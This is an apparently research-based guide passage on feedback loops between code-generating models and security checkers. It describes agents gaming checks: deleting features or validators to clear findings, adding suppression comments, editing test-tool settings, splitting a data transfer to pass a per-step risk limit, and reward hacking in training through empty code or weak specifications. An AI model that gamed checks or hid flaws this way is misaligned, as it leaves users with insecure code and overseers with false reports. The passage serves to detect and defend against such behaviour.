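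A second language model would also be a risky judge because false assurances can mislead it. In Liu and Gao's experiments, models were far less critical of notes that falsely confirmed a safety check than of false alarms. Such notes reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. A generator makes the same kind of claim when it contests a finding with "the input has already been checked".

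Telling the models to be more careful didn't reliably help. When one model verified each claim in a separate request and was then given the list of claims that failed, its accuracy on cases with false assurances rose by 12 percentage points. A second model's accuracy rose by about half as much, but that increase wasn't statistically significant.

It therefore seems best to choose the judge according to the kind of reason:

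| Reason | Example | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the code | The file name always comes from a fixed list | A static analyser or proof verifier |
| A requirement of the task | The server must accept outside connections | A comparison with a specification that the generator can't edit, and a person if the finding is serious |
| An acceptable risk | Only employees will use the program | A person |

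A program can check whether a quoted sentence appears in the specification, but it can't always determine whether the sentence justifies the flagged behavior. A blocking finding should keep blocking the generated program until the judge has decided.

Lunghi and colleagues have not tested their proposal, and the studies of warnings and audits used existing code, with no generator defending its own output. We don't know how often a generator would contest a correct finding, or how many cases a person would still have to read. A trial could combine the 83 server cases with a similar number of real flaws. It would need to count the required settings that stay in place and the real flaws that the judge lets through.

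## Detect output that passes the check without being safer

When a generator disputes a finding, the finding stays open for someone to judge. More often, the generator revises the program, and the loop accepts the new version because the next report no longer contains the finding. But the danger can remain after the finding disappears, so the loop needs other evidence that the program has become safer.

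### Four reasons a finding disappears

Suppose Semgrep flags the shell call in `preview`, the generator revises the function, and the next report is clean. One of these things has happened:

| What happened | Example | Function test | Independent security test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator fixed the flaw | The function passes a list of arguments and starts no shell | passes | passes |
| The generator broke the program | The function returns an empty text for every file | fails | usually passes |
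| The flaw is now where the checker doesn't look | A part of the project that the checker doesn't scan starts the shell | passes | fails |
| The generator switched off the checker for that line | A comment marks line 4 as an exception | passes | fails, unless the finding was a false alarm |

The function test shows whether the program is broken, and the security test whether a flaw remains. To find out whether the generator switched off the checker, someone has to compare the two versions and look for a new exemption in the code or the checker's settings.

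A security test can mislead if no one also tests whether the code works. With DeepSeek on BaxBench, Steering reduced the share of servers that Lunghi and colleagues could attack successfully from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share of servers that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, and an attack can't succeed against a server that doesn't respond.

A finding is silenced when it disappears but the program still works and is still insecure. The generator may have moved the flaw, added an exemption, or repaired the flagged line and left another flaw elsewhere.

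### Deleting the problem together with the feature

The easiest way to remove a finding is often to delete the code that caused it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) measured how often agents do this. She planted 31 violations of project rules, such as a new command without its required test, in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Three Claude models received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that Wynter's company develops. Each finding gave the location and goal of the repair, but no finished patch.

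In one version of the experiment, the checker also reported when an agent deleted a file that the pull request had added. In another, this deletion check was off. The table gives shares of 125 runs:

| Model | Deletion check | Violation gone | Violation gone, new files kept | Also compiles and keeps the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | off | 86% | 71% | 54% |
| Haiku 4.5 | on | 91% | 86% | 69% |
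| Sonnet 5.5 | off | 97% | 74% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | on | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 | off | 100% | 86% | 85% |
| Fable 5.1 | on | 100% | 100% | 93% |

Fable had a perfect score on the first measure with or without the deletion check, but it removed the new feature in 17 runs without the check and in none with it. With the check, removals fell from 29 to 2 for Sonnet and from 19 to 7 for Haiku. The check increased the cost per change by 13% to 42%, partly because more runs needed a second session. Much of the drop in the last column occurred because the agents had no compiler.

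The wrong measure can also reverse a comparison of models. Given no findings, Fable removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs. Counting every violation that disappeared as a success would put Fable ahead of Sonnet, 80% to 72%, but Sonnet's repair rate was slightly higher (47% against 45%).

The deletion check detects only removed or emptied files, so it misses smaller deletions. In 21 Python repairs, eight of them with the check on, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator, the code that rejects bad input. The validator depended on a part of the project that its file was not allowed to use, so deleting the validator satisfied the rule.

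An incomplete report can also mislead the generator. One pull request added a required parameter to a function but left four calls without it, and the checker reported only one of those calls. In four of five runs, Haiku repaired that call and stopped, and the next report showed no problems. Without the checker, Haiku had repaired all four calls every time. The other three calls had been faulty from the start, so the repair hadn't moved the flaw.

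### Why the outcome doesn't show intent

A generator can make a flaw disappear from the report without trying to deceive the checker. Wynter also gave the agents five pull requests that contained no violation, and Fable, working without the checker, still removed the new feature in 5 of 25 runs. The instruction was to fix any problems that the pull request introduced, and deleting the new code satisfies that instruction literally.

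The loop can produce the same pattern even when the generator doesn't respond to feedback. If a generator ignores every finding and writes each new version at random, the loop still rejects the versions with findings and accepts the first one without any. The flaws in accepted programs will then mostly be ones that the checker can't detect.

Knowledge of the flaw doesn't prove intent either. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) note in *SPLASH* that a capable model can often identify a flaw in a program it has just written when asked to review it. They interpret this as knowledge that stays inactive while the model writes.

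An experiment could change which files the checker scans and test whether flaws move to the unscanned files. A positive result would show that the generator responds to the checker, but not whether it does so deliberately or from a habit learned in training (a form of reward hacking). This distinction matters little for the design of the loop, because the same tests detect the remaining flaw in either case.

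### Warning-free programs and secure programs

Lunghi and colleagues compared four analyser-guided strategies (Comment, Steering and both versions of FDSP) with unguided generation for three models on RiskyPy, making 12 comparisons. In all 12, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. According to the independent judge, the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only 2 comparisons, both with DeepSeek.

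The difference is easy to see in the results of FDSP with Semgrep:

| Model | Works and has no warnings | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 17.8% → 46.6% | 31.5% → 27.4% |
| Qwen 72B | 19.2% → 48.9% | 34.7% → 30.1% |
| DeepSeek | 10.0% → 58.4% | 52.5% → 61.6% |

Good programs more than doubled with every model when judged by the analysers. By the independent measure, their share fell slightly with two models and rose with the third, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

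Warnings also disappear when the program stops working. With Qwen 14B, the same strategy reduced the share of programs that Semgrep flagged from 74.0% to 1.4%, but 52.0% of the final programs were both unflagged and broken.

Many of the original warnings were false alarms, and removing one makes a program warning-free but no more secure. The gap between the two measures therefore doesn't mean that the models hid flaws on a large scale.

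Lunghi and colleagues also counted silenced findings directly. Under Steering, the findings of a rule that had interrupted the model were silenced in 8.5% of cases for Qwen 14B, 7.9% for DeepSeek and 6.2% for Qwen 72B. These are upper bounds because the security verdict applies to the whole program. If the model repairs a flagged shell call, for example, but the program has an unrelated flaw, the case still counts as silenced. This probably happened often, since 34 of the 57 silenced cases involve the XML rule, whose repair is a simple replacement of the parser.

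The percentages are small partly because they include many cases that could not have been silenced, such as those where the finding remained or the unguided program was already secure. A developer who sees a clean report may want to know how often the guided program is secure in only the cases where the unguided program worked but was insecure, and the guided one works and no longer triggers the rule.

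| Model | Secure | Still insecure | Share still insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Qwen 72B | 15 | 20 | 57% |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 28 | 30% |

The counts are small, and the insecure counts again include unrelated flaws. Still, a clean report after guidance was much better evidence that the code was secure with DeepSeek than with either Qwen model.

### Flaws that the checker never reported

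Many more flaws pass without any revision, because the checker reports nothing about the first version. Lunghi and colleagues measured how many insecure but working programs the analysers flagged when the models wrote them without guidance:

| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure | Insecure working programs with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% to 87.3% | 4.2% to 5.6% |
| BaxBench, DeepSeek | 41.0% | 32.4% |
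| BaxBench, Qwen 72B | 61.2% | 41.5% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% to 58.0% | 80.0% to 93.8% |

RiskyPy's high figures are expected because its tasks were selected for triggering warnings. On SecEvalPlus, DeepSeek wrote about 215 working but insecure programs over three runs, and the analysers flagged 9 of them. The other programs, about 206, would have passed the check at the first attempt. By comparison, the same model had only 28 silenced findings across all three benchmarks.

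Rahman and colleagues found a similar miss rate in a larger study of 899 tasks and 12 generators. Analysers reported the right type of weakness in only 15% of the insecure working programs, and gave false alarms on 12% of the secure ones. One reason they miss weaknesses is that they often have no rule for detecting a missing protection, such as when a program stores passwords without a salt, which is random text added to each password so that equal passwords produce different stored values.

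A team should therefore run its checker on programs with known flaws before it looks for generators that evade the check. If the checker misses most of those flaws, better rules or additional tests will help more than any safeguard against silenced findings.

### Check properties that survive rearrangement

Some checks fail because the generator can rearrange its output without changing what the output does. Suppose a generator plans to send 800 customer records to another company. A checker assigns one risk point per 100 records and blocks any step with 8 points or more. The generator then splits the transfer into two steps of 400 records. Each step scores 4 points and passes, and the same 800 records leave the company.

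For a path whose steps have the risks r₁ to rₙ, the checker could apply either of two limits:

| Limit | Condition for passing | One step of 8 | Two steps of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per step | max(r₁, …, rₙ) < 8 | blocked | passes |
| Whole path | r₁ + … + rₙ < 8 | blocked | blocked |

The checker can apply the second limit without listing every path. In a graph without loops, it can work forward from the start, computing each node's total by adding the node's own risk to the highest total among the nodes that lead to it. A loop containing a risky step has no highest total unless the plan caps the number of repetitions, so the checker should require a cap.

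In this example, it is reasonable for the generator to split the transfer if the diagnostic reports only that the transfer is too large, and many people would do the same. A diagnostic that included the limit for the whole path would make clear that splitting doesn't help.

Adding up risks has weaknesses too. If the checker rounds each transfer's risk down, 16 transfers of 50 records each get a total risk score of zero. The generator could also spread the transfers over two runs, so the total has to carry over from one run to the next. A long workflow with ten harmless steps of 1 point each would exceed the limit and cause a false alarm.

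It is usually better to count something concrete, such as the number of records that leave the company, or to require a person's approval for any transfer to outsiders. The approval rule gives the same result whether there is one transfer or sixteen. A check for reviews shares this advantage only if it requires one on every path to a sensitive tool, not just somewhere. However, a strict approval rule also delays the harmless transfer of a single record.

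### Keep labels and permissions outside the generator's reach

A generator that can edit the rules, the tests or the labels can change the verdict without changing the program. Xavier and colleagues assume that an attacker can edit the workflow but not their graph checker, the extractor or the pipeline that runs them. The same division suits a generator that isn't malicious, with the generator writing the workflow and a person listing the sensitive tools and the steps that count as reviews. No one has yet tested whether a determined attacker could design a harmful workflow that passes all of Xavier and colleagues' checks.

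If only some files are protected, an agent may pass the check by changing others. *Mid-Harness* (2026), a study of agents that work in a terminal, includes a case where the tests failed and the agent wasn't allowed to edit them. It could still edit the test tool's settings, and two of its proposals were to make the tool ignore the error. A second model gave a score of 9 to the proposal that would work and 3 to the one that wouldn't. The change may have been justified, because the error concerned the way a test imported its types. But the second model scored the proposals on whether they would remove the error, without assessing whether the agent should suppress it.

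GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* recommends blocking any pull request that weakens the automated checks until someone justifies the change. Reviewers should look for removed or skipped tests, lower coverage thresholds, and checks that now run only under certain conditions. A program can find most of these changes by comparing the protected files before and after the change.

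Permissions can also prevent deletions. In an earlier study by Wynter, deleting a file required an approval that an unattended agent couldn't get, and the agents repaired 91% to 100% of the violations. She suggests the restriction may explain part of this high rate but hasn't tested its effect separately.

These restrictions take up people's time. Tests and settings sometimes have to change with the program, and a new tool can't run until someone has labelled it. If a project's tests change every day, requiring approval only when a change removes or weakens a test may be enough.

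### Forbid exemptions that the generator grants itself

Most analysers let programmers mark a line as an exception with a comment, which is normal when an analyser raises false alarms. Some systems let agents do this under fixed rules. In *CodeCureAgent* (2025), which processes SonarQube's warnings, one model first decides whether a warning is real, and another then repairs the code or suppresses the warning. The system is prompted to prefer an exemption for a single line, because an exemption for a whole class could also hide warnings about code added later.

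*AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type information to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't resolve an error without changing what the program does, it inserts a suppression comment. It flags suspected bugs for a person to review and explains the harmless cases. After each edit, a separate tool translates the code back into plain JavaScript and compares it with the original, so an agent can't change the program's behaviour unnoticed.

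Nobody seems to have published figures for 2025 or 2026 on how often coding agents add suppression comments without being asked. GitHub writes that some agents remove tests or skip checks to get a change accepted, but gives no rate. thai-lint has a *Lazy Ignores Linter* that looks specifically for unjustified exemptions from AI agents, which suggests that some developers find them a nuisance but doesn't show how common they are.

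A loop can prevent silent exemptions, even if their rate is unknown, by running the analyser with suppression comments disabled or rejecting any version that adds one. The generator can still report a finding as a false alarm. thai-lint requires a justification at the top of the file, approved by a person. But a generator that writes the file can also write the approval, so the approval should be stored where the generator can't edit it.

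The amount of review work depends on the number of false alarms. If about half of the findings on working programs are false, as on RiskyPy, many contested findings will wait for a decision. An analyser can settle some of them. Across four different models, EVIDENT, the system by Li and colleagues, dismissed 48.8% to 63.8% of the false alarms and no confirmed bugs. People would still have to review the remaining third to half of the false alarms.

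### Limit the number of attempts

Each revision gives the checker another opportunity to miss something. Suppose every attempt is unsafe, the checker misses each one with probability p, and the misses are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. A checker that detects 90% of unsafe programs would therefore let one through in 41% of such loops. The limit of three revisions suggested earlier allows four attempts, which gives 34%.

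Misses are rarely independent, though. An analyser returns the same result each time it is run on the same pattern, and models tend to repeat their mistakes. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, 86% of the programs that worked but were insecure came from tasks where all of the model's other working attempts were insecure too. This could be partly because some security tests enforce requirements that were not stated in the task.

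The effect of correlation depends on its form. In the first three rows of this table, the checker misses 10% of first attempts:

| How the misses are related | Chance that one of five unsafe attempts passes |
|---|---|
| Independent | 41% |
| The checker always misses 5% of the flaws, and misses the others 5.3% of the time | 28% |
| The checker always misses 10% of the flaws and never misses the others | 10% |
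| The chance of a miss rises from 10% to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% as the generator adapts | 85% |

Limiting the number of attempts doesn't reduce the danger from flaws that the checker always misses, because they pass at the first attempt. Only a better checker or a different test will find them. A limit helps most when the generator gradually moves towards code that the checker can't judge. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens, so the numbers in the last row are only illustrative.

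These figures are for the worst case, in which the generator never writes a safe program. If half of its attempts are safe and the checker accepts those, a loop of five attempts with independent misses has only about a 9% chance of ending with an unsafe program, compared with 5% for a single attempt. A diagnostic that leads to real repairs therefore reduces both the risk and the number of rounds.

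A low limit ends the loop before it can repair the few programs that need more rounds. The limit should cover the whole task, including restarts, so that an agent can't get more rounds by starting again.

### Record every attempt

A program that passes the check on the fourth attempt deserves more scrutiny than one that passes on the first. The final code doesn't show how many versions the checker rejected, so reviewers need a record of the attempts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 41 of 203 surveyed developers said they log or audit their coding agents' actions.

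The loop should keep each version of the code with the checker's full report, the settings used and any exemptions. The loop has to write this record itself, since an agent's own account may be wrong. *AgentLens* (2026) summarizes 32 reviews of agents' work, 13 of which describe unverifiable or overstated claims about testing. Some agents reported that checks had passed when they had failed.

Reading every record would take too long. In the same survey of developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A program can select the records worth reading, such as those where a finding disappeared along with a function, test or file, or where a revision moved the flagged operation elsewhere.

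Storing the rejected versions costs little, but they may contain passwords or customer data, so the record needs the same protection as the project.

### Keep an independent test out of the loop

None of these measures reveals a flaw that no rule covers, so some accepted programs need a test that the generator hasn't adapted to. A second analyser may be a poor choice for this test. When Semgrep guided the revisions, Bandit's warnings also became rarer, but Lunghi and colleagues consider this weak evidence of better security because the two tools share rules for the most common patterns. Attacking a running copy of the program in an isolated environment provides better evidence.

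Such tests take a lot of work, because someone who understands the possible weakness has to write them for each kind of task. A team can reduce this work by testing a random sample of the accepted programs. If 8% of the accepted programs are insecure and the test detects every flaw, a sample of 20 will contain no insecure program in 19% of cases, and a sample of 50 in 1.5%. Fifty programs are therefore enough to notice a problem of this size, though not to measure it precisely.

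The results should go to the people who maintain the checker. If the generator receives them, the test stops being independent. After the study, for example, Wynter's company changed its checker, which now reports all four faulty calls.

Rahman and colleagues offer a partial substitute for tasks without a security test. They first remove all comments, so that a remark such as "input already checked" can't influence the verdict. A model then receives the program twice, once with an instruction to review its security and once to review its style. In both cases, it should reproduce the program unchanged if nothing needs fixing. The system doesn't let the model write anything, but calculates how likely it would be to reproduce each token. The score for a token is

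d = log p(token in the style review) − log p(token in the security review)

A high score means the model would probably have written something else at this point for security reasons. A missing check raises the score of the code that follows the gap, so the method can detect omissions that leave no pattern for an analyser to match. The most suspicious statement was the vulnerable one in 58% of insecure programs, compared with 9% for a random choice, so the scores could show a reviewer where to begin.

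The total score can also help choose between several programs for the same task. Choosing by score gave a secure program in 74% of the cases where the choice mattered, compared with 54% for choosing at random. But choosing can't help if every candidate is insecure. A loop that uses the score to select programs also needs a different test to measure its results.

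## Use the checker's verdict in training

In a feedback loop, the model uses a diagnostic to revise one program, but the model itself doesn't change, so it can make the same mistakes on the next task. A developer who can train the model can use the checker's results to train it to write fewer programs that get flagged.

### Preference pairs

One method needs two programs for the same task, one that the checker flags and one that it doesn't. The two versions of `preview`, with and without the shell, would make such a pair. Training then makes the clean version more likely and the flagged one less likely. A common technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes this quantity for each pair:

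loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred program and y⁻ is the other. π is the probability that the current model writes a given program for this task, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. With β = 1, if training doubles the probability of the clean program y⁺ and halves that of the flagged program y⁻, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

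The formula treats the whole program as good or bad, even though the two versions of `preview` differ in only two lines. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces a variant that focuses on the parts that differ. This variant reduced security issues by 19% to 40%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

The formula does not account for whether the programs work. If the clean version returns empty text for every file, training makes that behavior more common, so someone should test both programs before using them as a pair.

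### The 20% reduction at ISP RAS

*Tuning LLM in secure code generation* (Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ISP RAS, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for system programming. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with DPO in three rounds, using pairs from CodePreference, an existing collection of correct and incorrect programs. They report that this reduced errors, including vulnerabilities, by 20%, as measured by Svace, the institute's analyser.

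The paper doesn't derive the 20%, but one of its measurements fits:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MultiEval, programs in which Svace found an error | 30.6% | 24.2% |
| HumanEval, programs in which Svace found an error | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| HumanEval, programs that passed the function tests | 84.8% | 86.6% |

In the first row, the error rate fell by 6.4 percentage points, a relative drop of 21%. MultiEval has 376 tasks, so about 24 more programs were free of errors. On HumanEval, the difference was two programs.

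The way the researchers built MultiEval probably exaggerates the gain. They started with 16,534 public tasks and kept those where Svace found an error in a first attempt by one of a group of Qwen models, which included the model they later trained. The test is therefore likely to include tasks where that model happened to fail before training, but it may omit tasks where the model fails only after training. The researchers also didn't run function tests on MultiEval, so a program in which Svace finds no errors may still do the wrong thing.

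In a test with eight programming languages, the unweighted average share of vulnerable programs was almost unchanged, at 36.4% before training and 36.5% afterwards. The share fell from 41.0% to 38.3% for C but rose from 36.4% to 42.6% for PHP. The study is therefore some evidence that preference pairs reduce ordinary programming errors, but not that they make programs more secure.

### A reward for function and for clean reports

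Reinforcement learning doesn't need prepared pairs. The model writes several programs for a task, and a reward function gives each one a number. Training then makes programs with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. A simple reward is

r = w_F · F + w_S · S

where F is 1 if the program passes its function tests and S is 1 if the checker reports nothing. The weights w_F and w_S determine what the model learns. The table applies two choices of weights, and two rules that multiply instead of adding, to three versions of `preview`:

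| Version | F | S | F + 2S | 2F + S | F · S | F · (1 + S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, but uses the shell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Returns an empty text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Works and uses no shell | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Every rule gives the highest reward to a version that both works and is clean, but this helps only if the model sometimes writes one. Suppose that in a group of four attempts, three use the shell and one returns empty text. With F + 2S, the average reward is 1.25, so the empty version is above average and becomes more likely. With 2F + S, the average is 1.75, so the empty version is below average and becomes less likely. With F · S, all four programs get 0 and the model learns nothing. The remaining rule, which rewards a clean report only if the program works, also makes the empty version less likely, but it reinforces the shell version until the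 model writes something better.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) follows the same idea as the last rule. It gives a program that passes its tests a lower reward if Bandit reports a serious problem. It also gives partial credit, because its tasks are contest problems that models rarely solve completely.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that rewards based only on an analyser push models towards short or empty code. It quotes PurpCode's developers, who found that with all-or-nothing rewards "models learn that generating no code is always 'secure'".

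Function tests would prevent this, but they are expensive to write for thousands of training tasks. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, instead compare each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training. The reward has three parts:

- 2 points if the program seems secure, otherwise 0
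- 1 point if its length is between 30% below and 50% above the old program's, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for larger differences
- up to 1 point for a structure similar to the old program's

Suppose the old program has 20 lines and a flaw. Repeating it earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, while an empty file earns 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. A repair with four extra lines and a similarity of 0.8 earns 2 + 1 + 0.8 = 3.8. But a one-word change that removes the flaw and also stops the program from working could earn almost 4. The server that no longer accepts outside connections would be an example. This reward therefore discourages deletion but not overcompliance.

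Wu and colleagues also replaced the analyser with a language model trained to recognize vulnerabilities. They argue that analysers cover too few weaknesses, take too long to check thousands of programs per training step, and often need complete code that compiles. On four detection benchmarks, their model found an average of 81% of the vulnerable programs, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Training with this model's verdicts as the reward raised a combined measure of safety and function by about 10%, while earlier methods lowered it by 14% to 54%.

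### Rewards from compilers and proof verifiers

Several other projects base a model's reward on a checker's results. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) presents REAL, which combines program analysis with function tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares five kinds of reward, one of which is the Pylint score converted to a number between 0 and 1. Yue and colleagues describe methods that use verifiers' results to improve workflow graphs.

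A sound proof verifier can't accept a program that violates its specification, but its verdict can still be a misleading reward. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model's average reward for Dafny programs started at 0.022 and rose quickly. Training took about 200,000 calls to the verifier. The paper cautions that the higher reward doesn't necessarily show progress on the original tasks, because a model can also raise its reward by changing what the verifier has to prove.

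In *Re:Form*, a model that had to write specifications for existing code earned its reward with specifications so weak that almost any code would satisfy them. The researchers then added a reward that compares the new specification's logical strength with that of a reference specification.

### Flagged code and exploitable code

A pattern-matching analyser can be wrong about the program itself. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, measured how often this happens in a project that trains two kinds of model against each other. An attacker completes a programming task while hiding a weakness in the code, and a reviewer tries to find it. The researchers took 600 code changes from the attacker, ran a static analyser on them and then tried to exploit each one in an isolated copy of the application:

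| | Exploit works | No exploit works |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser flags the change | 390 | 35 |
| Analyser reports nothing | 19 | 156 |

The two verdicts agree in 546 cases, or 91.0%. But both methods classify roughly 70% of the changes as vulnerable, so they would agree 57.6% of the time by chance. The analyser flagged 18.3% of the changes that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6% of the changes that an exploit could trigger.

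Pahwa and colleagues reward the attacker only if the change passes its tests, completes the task and contains a weakness that a real exploit can use. If a finding were enough to earn the reward, the attacker could earn it with code that only looks dangerous, as in the 35 cases. Running the exploit takes little extra time because the application is already running for the function tests. The exploit programs exist before training starts because, if the attacker wrote its own, the easiest way to succeed would be to write a worthless exploit that always reports success.

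A generator that should write safe code is rewarded for the opposite outcome, so the 19 missed cases matter more. If a clean report earned the reward, 19 of the 175 unflagged changes (11%) would earn it despite having a working exploit. The 35 false alarms would train the generator to avoid harmless code. These rates come from code that an attacker wrote, so they may differ for ordinary programs. An exploit test also has gaps, because each exploit covers only one type of weakness and a failed attempt doesn't prove that the code is safe.

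### Why training makes a loophole permanent

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function instead of doing the task. The empty program and the weak specification are both examples. Silencing a checker's finding in a feedback loop can look the same, but it affects only that program. In training, the reward makes the behavior more likely on later tasks, including those that no checker will inspect.

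Training can quickly make a rare behavior common. Suppose a model hides a flaw from the checker in 1% of its programs, and hiding it earns more reward on average than attempting a repair, because repairs often fail. If each round of training doubles the odds of hiding the flaw, the odds rise from 1:99 to 128:99 after seven rounds, and the model hides it in 56% of its programs. The doubling is only an illustration, and the real speed depends on the rewards and the training method.

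Training also removes a warning sign. When a model revises its code after a checker reports a finding, a reviewer can compare the flagged version with the one that passed and check whether the flaw was fixed or only hidden. A trained model's first attempt may already contain the hidden flaw, so the record shows only a clean report.

With DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of programs, so it doesn't get new rewards for loopholes it discovers during training. It can still learn any mistakes the checker made when sorting the pairs.

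### How Reflection protected Beam's rewards

Even a rare loophole matters when a model makes enough attempts. Beam, a coding and reasoning model from the company Reflection, made more than 100 million attempts during four weeks of reinforcement learning. At that scale, a loophole that the model finds once in every 100,000 attempts would earn a reward about 1,000 times.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safeguards for two kinds of training task, changes to software projects and work in a terminal. The rewards for these come from running the result, not from static analysis:

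| How an agent could earn an undeserved reward | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Change the environment in which the tests run | Run the tests in a separate environment |
| Find the solution in the project's history | Remove later changes and leftover files from the project |
| Do nothing and still pass | Keep a terminal task only if a script that does nothing fails five times and the reference solution passes five times |
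| Submit an incomplete solution that the tests accept | Let an adversarial agent with a list of known tricks try this on the terminal tasks, and discard every task where it succeeds |
| Use a trick that none of these measures prevents | Have another model read the code that passes a project's tests, and set the reward to zero if it finds a trick |

The verifier for a terminal task originally ran in the same environment as the agent, but Reflection separated the two because the shared environment was vulnerable to reward hacking. Reflection also looked for tests that reject good solutions. One model searched for requirements that the task description didn't justify and, where practical, wrote an alternative solution to show that the tests wrongly rejected it.

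Closing known loopholes doesn't stop an agent from looking for others. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes leaks in the environment, such as an uncleaned project history, from shortcuts that the model actively seeks. Its results suggest that removing leaks reduces the benefit of several known tricks, but the paper also adds a system that monitors the agent's actions. The approach in the last row of the table has a similar purpose and depends on how well a language model recognizes reward hacking.

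### How well models recognize reward hacking

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with 517 records of coding sessions, 268 of which contain a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them. The hacks range from altered tests to longer time limits that conceal slow code.

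GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, scored 45% when it judged one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. The score combines missed hacks and false alarms, so 63% isn't the share of hacks the model found. Claude Opus 4.5, when judging single sessions, raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. All six models date from January 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

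The models detected altered tests much more reliably than hacks that take an understanding of the task to spot. They also often wrongly reported that nothing was wrong when the user in the session accepted the result or the agent openly described its shortcut.

Comparison worked best when most sessions in a group were honest, and the models became worse at identifying hacks as the share of hacks grew. This is a problem for training because a hack that the judge misses early can spread, leaving fewer honest attempts for comparison. Reflection's adversarial agent can avoid some of this by finding loopholes before training begins.

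### Train on the verdict or keep it as a test

Training on a checker's verdict mainly helps by making more programs acceptable at the first attempt, which saves later users retries. It might also help models that can't use diagnostics well, such as the two Qwen models that often broke programs while removing a finding.

But a clean report afterwards is weaker evidence. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 40 are insecure, and the checker flags 30 of those. Training then removes all the findings:

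| | Insecure and flagged | Insecure and unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 |
| After training, if the model learned to avoid all 30 flaws | 0 | 10 |
| After training, if it learned to avoid 15 and hide the other 15 | 0 | 25 |

The checker flags nothing in either of the last two rows. Before training, the loop could have blocked the 30 flagged programs, so only 10 insecure programs would have run. In the last row it blocks none, and 25 insecure programs run.

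*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) gives evidence that real training can go wrong in this way. It compares several security rewards for two Qwen2.5-Coder models. When REAL's static analyser was the only source of the security score, the smaller model's reward kept rising but its combined rate on tasks outside the training set eventually fell, so someone watching only the reward would have continued training.

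Sound checkers are an exception, because training against them doesn't weaken their guarantee. A compiler that rejects every program without the right capability does so however the generator was trained. Training can only shift the remaining flaws to what the guarantee doesn't cover, such as weak specifications or false assumptions. For a type checker with fixed rules and a restricted language like Scala's safe mode, the benefits of training probably outweigh this risk.

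The case for training on a pattern-matching analyser is much weaker. The analysers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, so almost all of those programs would receive the full safety reward. The choice of analyser also matters. *PurpCode* (2025) reports that Amazon's CodeGuru detected 11 of 25 critical types of weakness and CodeQL only 4, so a reward based on CodeQL would give a model no reason to avoid the other 21. Mistakes are also harder to correct after training. If a rule wrongly flags a required setting, a team that uses the analyser only in the loop can add an exception immediately, whereas a model that has learned to avoid the setting everywhere needs new training.

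Most teams should therefore use pattern-matching analysers in the loop but not in training. A team that trains anyway should give the security reward only to code that passes the function tests, base that reward on whether exploits work instead of on analyser findings where it can, and reserve some security tests that never affect the reward. It should stop training when the combined rate on the reserved tests stops improving, even if the reward is still rising. Using the reserved tests to decide when to stop, or to choose among 20 versions of the model, gradually turns them into a training signal, so the final measurement needs a separate set of unused tests.
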